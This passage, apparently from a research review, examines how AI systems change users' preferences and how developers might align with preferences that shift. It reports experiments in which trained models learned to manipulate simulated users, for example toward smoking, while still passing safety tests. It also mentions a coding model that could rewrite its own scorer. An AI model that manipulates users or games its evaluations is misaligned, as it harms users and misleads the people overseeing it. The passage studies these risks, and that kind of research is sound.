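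The safeguards worked only partly. Adding safety examples throughout training improved the model's scores on safety tests more than it improved its behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy.

The main weakness of the experiment is that its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues admit that the smoking scenario is unrealistic, and the simulation can't show how many real people would reward such answers. The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges, so the model was mostly exploiting weaknesses that users already had. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn through training to influence users in ways that raise its ratings, but it does not show a chatbot giving users a lasting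 new taste because that taste brings more reward later, as in the music example.

### How much moral judgements vary between sessions

Preferences can be an unstable target even when no AI system is influencing them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as the years of life they would gain, how much they used to drink, and how many children depended on them. Each session had 60 choices. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details reordered each time. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

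When asked the same question repeatedly, people departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20% of the time. They were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient and less so when the choice involved more trade-offs. A system trained on one session would therefore be least reliable on the hardest cases, where people might most want its help.

Keswani and colleagues then trained a separate model on each person's answers. Error rates were 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable than for people who were stable in both. When they trained a single language model on pooled answers, the gap was 5 points, but that model made more errors for everyone.

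Noise could account for much of this gap. If someone gives her usual answer 80% of the time, even a perfect model of her views will be wrong about 20% of her answers. But random noise would not make a model less accurate over time. For the least stable group, models made more errors the more questions people had answered since training in three of four tests, and the fourth narrowly missed statistical significance. So the way some of these people made decisions had probably changed within days.

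The answers don't show whether a change was an improvement. Some people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a system should follow their later answers, or they may have been tired, in which case their earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone aren't enough to tell whether a change was an improvement, and that researchers should also ask people for their reasons.

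Two weeks of questions about imaginary patients may not show how people's moral views change over years, and the people who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. The study still gives a useful baseline. If people's ratings change after two weeks of using an AI system, some of the change would probably have happened without it.

### When a fixed target is good enough

Many of the tasks people give AI systems hardly depend on taste. A payroll program is right or wrong whatever its users have come to like, and developers can score it by running it. Taste still affects details such as how many comments the code should have, but a change in taste there does little harm. Automatic scoring can also be tampered with, although this doesn't involve human preferences. *Controllable AI* describes research on a coding task in which the model could rewrite the program that scored it.

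Frequent retraining may be enough for tastes that drift slowly. In the month-long chatbot trial by Kirk and colleagues, engagement ratings of the cold versions rose so slowly that a developer who collected new ratings each month would be at most about four points behind on a 100-point scale. That is much less than the 11-point gap between the warm and cold versions in the first session.

Retraining helps less when the system itself changes people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues warn that people may ask for more of what the system has taught them to want.

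Each round of retraining also requires developers to decide how much weight to give new ratings relative to old ones, even if they only accept a default weight on recent data. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), which reviews ways of updating language models over time, describes this as a conflict between values rather than a problem of forgetting. Unlike forgetting a fact, which makes a model worse, dropping last year's preferences may be what its users want.

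## Ways to align AI when preferences change

A developer who accepts that preferences change still has to decide which ones a system should serve. Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers, which they call notions of alignment, and concluded that each one either rewards unwanted influence in some situations or makes the system too cautious to be very useful.

In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The table shows the result under each notion, assuming that Bob starts out uninterested and that the system plans many steps ahead (except under myopic reward).

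| Notion | Preferences that count | Should the system convert Bob? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Those he starts with | No |
| Real-time reward | Those he has at each step | Yes |
| Myopic reward | Those he has now, ignoring all later steps | No |
| Final reward | Those he ends up with | Yes |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the system | No |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at each step, provided the system doesn't change them | No |
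| Privileged reward | One set that the developer considers correct | Depends on the developer's choice |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have | No |

The notions that protect Bob here go wrong in other cases.

### Past preferences

Initial reward lets people bind their later selves. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for junk food. If she later tells it to ignore this and order a burger, an assistant that serves her initial preferences will refuse. The refusal may be what she needs if she has a passing craving, but not if she has thought it over and changed her mind.

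This notion rules out any change that the person's earlier self would have rated badly, including good ones. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences, the system will try to keep him one, and will try to revive his interest if he loses it.

Judging outcomes by a person's original preferences can also push the person away from those preferences. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would never pursue it without encouragement, and he would hate being a poet if he became one. A system that judges everything by his original ambition will persuade him to become a poet and keep him writing poetry even though it makes him miserable.

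### Present preferences

Real-time reward permits any influence that increases the total reward. The system loses 100 points for showing Bob the first conspiracy theory, because he dislikes it, but gains 100 for each later one. Converting him therefore produces a net gain from the third one onwards.

Myopic reward removes the incentive for such campaigns by counting only the next step. It still rewards influence that works immediately, such as a misleading headline. It also makes the system less capable. For example, a myopic language tutor would have no incentive to set a dull exercise that helps the pupil next month.

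### Future preferences

The case for final reward is that people are often better judges of an experience afterwards. But it only discourages influence that the person ends up disliking. Alice's assistant might learn that soothing her worries about her health makes her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up content with her diet, and by her final preferences the assistant would have done a good job. In Bob's case, final reward favours turning him into a conspiracy theorist even if the system plans only one step ahead, because he would already be one when he judges that step.

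### Preferences without the system

Natural shifts reward avoids holding people to their old preferences. If a listener would have come to love jazz through her friends anyway, the system can serve that taste when it develops. However, it gives the system no reason to help her develop in ways she wouldn't have without it. It also doesn't protect Derek, because he would have kept his ambition without the system's influence, so the system would still push him into poetry.

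Constrained real-time reward does protect him, because it forbids the system to alter how his preferences develop. Within that limit, the system can satisfy whatever he wants at the time. But most useful actions have some effect on what people want. A language tutor would break the rule as soon as its lessons led pupils to enjoy reading. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues tried, the only optimal policy under this notion was to do nothing.

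### Ideal or unanimous preferences

A developer could instead give priority to one set of preferences, such as those the person would have without cognitive biases. This works if the developer picks well, but there is no agreed way to pick. Even a good choice can lead to Derek's problem if satisfying the chosen preferences changes him so that he no longer has them.

ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability, avoids choosing. It lets a system follow a plan only if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates the plan at least as highly as doing nothing:

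score of the plan under θ ≥ score of doing nothing under θ, for every θ

Suppose a listener could develop either of two tastes, and having no music service scores 4 under both. A plan that scores 8 under one taste and 5 under the other passes, because both scores are above 4. A plan that scores 20 and 3 fails, because 3 is below 4. If several plans pass, the system picks one for which any alternative that scores higher under one taste scores lower under the other.

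This permits influence that all of a person's possible selves would welcome, but any one of them can veto a plan. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only plan that passes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when a system has no unambiguously good action, its developers should ask whether to build it at all.

### Why no notion works everywhere

We can't use mathematics alone to decide which notion to use, because the same numbers can describe a good change or a bad one. If the example used string quartets instead of conspiracy theories, converting Bob would look more like education.

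Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must choose between adding value cautiously, which risks doing too little, and judging which kinds of influence are acceptable, which risks getting it wrong. Their deliberately simple examples show that each notion of alignment can fail, but not how often it would. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help their friends in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

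### When there is no life without AI to compare with

Several of these notions depend on knowing how someone's preferences would have developed without the system. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system has the option of doing nothing and that we know what would happen if it took that option. They acknowledge that this is hard to establish in practice, and say that developers should be more careful about influence where it is hardest to establish.

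The comparison becomes less informative as AI-made content spreads. Suppose a listener uses five music services, and half the songs on each are AI-made. If we take one away, she spends the time on the other four, and her taste ends up the same. By this comparison, none of the five has influenced her, although together they may have changed her taste a great deal. To measure their joint effect, researchers would have to compare her with someone who heard little AI music, who may be unusual in other ways.

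Records of people's tastes from before AI music became common avoid that problem, but tastes would have changed since then anyway. Starting to measure tastes before a new kind of content spreads, and introducing it in some places earlier than others, would give a better comparison.

Even a perfect estimate of life without the system may be the wrong standard. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human tutor, since nobody expects a tutor to leave a pupil's interests unchanged. They add that comparing a system's effects with what would happen without intervention is inadequate when someone is already heading for harm, as with an addiction.

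### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran's own proposal, Constructive Alignment, treats influence on preferences as something to govern, since no system can avoid it entirely. The system tries to improve a person's wellbeing over time, as best it can estimate it, within five constraints:

- Inner coherence limits conflict between layers of preference, such as short-term wants and lasting values.
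- Reflective endorsement limits how far the person would reject the course of events when looking back on it.
- Bounded influence limits how far the system moves preferences from where they would otherwise have been.
- Epistemic integrity forbids the system to increase factual errors that shape preferences.
- Empowerment under uncertainty favours keeping options open when the system is unsure what the person wants.

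A service would break the epistemic integrity constraint if it encouraged the listener's mistaken belief that her playlists contain no AI songs, even if she enjoyed every song.

Some of the constraints are weak alone. A service could make the listener more coherent by persuading her to stop caring whether musicians earn a living. Reflective endorsement relies on her final preferences, so the writer who came to love a chatbot's flattery could pass. Bounded influence is meant to catch such cases by giving each system a budget, B:

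total influence = sum over time of the gap between her preferences with the system and without it ≤ B

Suppose we measure a listener's taste for AI songs from 0 to 1. If a service raises it by another 0.02 each month above where it would have been, the monthly gaps add up to 1.56 over a year. A rise of 0.13 in the first month that then persists uses the same amount of the budget. Because we count the gap every month, a lasting change uses up the budget faster than a temporary one of the same size.

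Kanwal and Tran also want to limit how quickly preferences change, but their formula caps the gap at each moment rather than its growth from one moment to the next. With a cap of 0.15, the sudden rise of 0.13 would pass, while the gradual one would break the limit in the eighth month. Comparing each month's gap with the previous month's would fix this.

The formula also compares average outcomes. If a system were equally likely to push her towards either of two opposite tastes, the pushes could cancel out in the average and its measured influence would be zero.

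Kanwal and Tran present the proposal as a sketch and leave open how to measure the layers of preference, what to compare the system with, and how large the budget should be. Constructive Alignment is therefore more useful for now as a list of things to measure than as a training method. Kanwal and Tran also suggest that requirements should rise with a system's influence, so a tool that someone uses briefly could have a simpler model of preferences.

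### Assistants that adapt to changing norms

In their July 2026 paper, Tomašev and colleagues also applied their model of value lock-in to a simulated society of 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant. The values that suited people's circumstances kept changing during the simulation.

For a single user whose circumstances change steadily, the delay in adapting is

steps behind = (α + λ) / (λ × w)

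As before, α is the strength of the assistant's pull towards its picture of the user, λ is how quickly it updates that picture, and w is how quickly the user learns from experience. With the model's default values (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the user stays 40 steps behind, compared with 20 if the assistant has no pull. The delay grows as α increases.

Social change may slow too if institutions follow what people currently value. If institutions respond to public opinion as quickly as people learn from experience, social norms in the model change at half the speed that outside conditions alone would produce. The default assistants reduce that fraction to a third. Tomašev and colleagues call this effect double stagnation.

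Their remedy is to let the assistant's pull vary:

change in α = −η × α × (mismatch)² + κ × (normal α − α)

The mismatch is the distance between the user's values and those that suit the circumstances. η and κ set how fast the pull weakens and recovers. After a sudden change in society, the pull weakens until the user adapts. In the simulation, weakening the pull wasn't enough by itself, because the assistant's outdated picture later drew the user back. Having the assistant also update its picture faster during the change largely solved the problem.

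A real assistant would have difficulty applying this remedy because it would have to know which values suit the circumstances. In the model, a person who rejects a widespread but unjust norm looks the same as one who hasn't caught up. The remedy would therefore weaken the assistant's support for the dissenter's existing values just when they were resisting pressure to conform. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that such resistance can be morally necessary, and they don't claim that fitting in is always good.

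The model also describes assistants that hold people back, whereas the music service in the running example moves the listener towards something new. Faster updating would not stop that, because the service would just learn her new taste sooner.

### Norms for the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should be aligned with standards suited to their roles rather than with preferences. They argue that learned rewards work only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their different values on one scale. A general assistant deals with too many situations, and people's preferences change too much between them, so it should instead meet the standards of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in a system would help negotiate its standards.

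Whether it is acceptable to influence someone's taste depends partly on the influencer's role. A music teacher is supposed to change what pupils enjoy, and may make them practise pieces they dislike, whereas a jukebox is supposed to play what people pick. If a streaming service presents itself as more like a jukebox, its users can object when it trains them to like music that is cheaper for it to provide, even if they now enjoy that music.

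Norms can change as well. If millions of people get used to flattering companions, they may come to think that a good companion should flatter. Even so, agreed norms would probably change more slowly than one person's ratings, and people can debate them openly. Norms are even harder to set for new roles, because we have no long-established practice for what an AI companion owes its user.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

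Two leading developers have published standards of this kind for their assistants. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith describe how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They want Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and not to encourage excessive engagement or dependence that isn't in a user's genuine interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. They describe flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation as corrosive, but they also warn against paternalism.

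The test for dependence is whether the person "would endorse" it "on reflection". This works well for a programmer who would rather have working code than a lesson in writing it, but less well for gradual changes of taste, because the passage doesn't specify when the person should reflect. The writer might reject her dependence on praise in January and endorse it in December.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". When it announced the February 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that its models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. A rule against agendas applies most clearly to deliberate influence, but a user's preferences may also change without anyone having an agenda, as the user gradually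 gets used to a chatbot's style.

The rules on style could even contribute to such a change. OpenAI wants a model to depart from defaults such as truthfulness only when a user explicitly asks, but lets it adapt its tone and style to implicit cues. This is convenient for someone who writes briefly and wants brief answers. But if a chatbot becomes warmer whenever a user responds well to warmth, the user's taste and the chatbot's manner could change together without anyone deciding that they should.

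Both companies say their models don't always behave as intended. OpenAI tests its models against the Model Spec with a set of scenarios. Such tests can catch a flattering answer, but researchers would also have to measure a person's taste over time to find out whether a year of answers has changed it.

### Who decides which changes are acceptable

One objection to governing preferences is that it gives developers more power over users. To keep the listener within an influence budget, a music service would have to track her taste closely and predict how different mixes would change it. A company that wanted her to accept cheaper AI songs could use the same predictions to shift her taste toward them faster.

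Carroll and colleagues reply that companies can influence people on purpose without a model of changing preferences, by rewarding a system for the outcome they want. Avoiding unwanted side effects is harder and requires developers to model them. Kanwal and Tran add that every design already shapes preferences, so declining to govern this influence leaves it in place and harder to see.

These are good reasons to measure influence, but they don't show that the company should decide how much is acceptable. In *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, Rozenshtein (2026) points out that Anthropic's constitution treats the company's own decision-making processes as the final authority. The constitution places Anthropic above the businesses that build on Claude, and those businesses above users. OpenAI doesn't want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on their own views of what is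 good for society, because OpenAI would then be ruling on moral questions for everyone. But someone still has to decide which time on the site is beneficial.

Central standards could also make users more alike. Tomašev and colleagues added a set of values chosen by the developer to one version of their model. These values pulled different subcultures towards the same centre, even when people had little influence on one another. Developers could reduce this risk by using principles that vary with the context. They could also limit how far a system may shift people's preferences, without favouring any direction, and let outside auditors see measurements of those shifts.

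### Measures available now

Developers don't have to settle these questions before they start to measure and limit preference change.

**Ratings after weeks of use.** A service can ask people what they think of a song or chatbot after the novelty has worn off. This matters because much of the warm versions' early advantage in the four-week chatbot trial faded. The trial didn't test whether training a chatbot on the later ratings would produce a better one. Late ratings also share the weakness of final reward, because the system may have changed the person giving them.

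**Comparison groups.** A service can address that weakness by randomly keeping some willing users on an unpersonalised version, or off the system altogether. After a few months, both groups would rate the same unfamiliar songs in a blind test. The service would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.12 standard deviations, the size of the overall effect on opinions in the X experiment. For a difference of 0.05, it would need about 6,300 in each group, which is still few for a large service.

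Researchers have used this approach for social media, though mostly to study attitudes and wellbeing. Kanwal and Tran note that in the 2018 experiment that reduced polarization by getting people to leave Facebook, participants who left also followed the news less but reported greater wellbeing. This is a reason to measure several outcomes, since a company that looked only at wellbeing would have missed the fall in news consumption.

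**Limits on optimising engagement.** A company can stop rewarding a system for hours of use, or for results that depend on the user's later taste. Experiments with chronological feeds come closest to testing this. On Facebook and Instagram, these feeds reduced use without measurably changing political attitudes, and on X, switching the algorithm off didn't reverse the effects of switching it on. Limits may therefore work better if companies introduce them before users have formed habits and chosen accounts to follow.

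**User control over variety.** A service can let people filter out AI songs, ask for more unfamiliar music, or reset what it has learned about them. People do use some controls like these, such as the daily limits in the phone-use trial. But the playlist experiment suggests that people who set the level of variety in advance may ask for more than they will enjoy.

Control is also less useful if people's tastes change before they think to use it. A listener could decide in January that at least a third of her mix should come from human musicians she doesn't know, and have the setting expire after six months. The setting would protect her tastes from changing unnoticed until July, when she could decide again.
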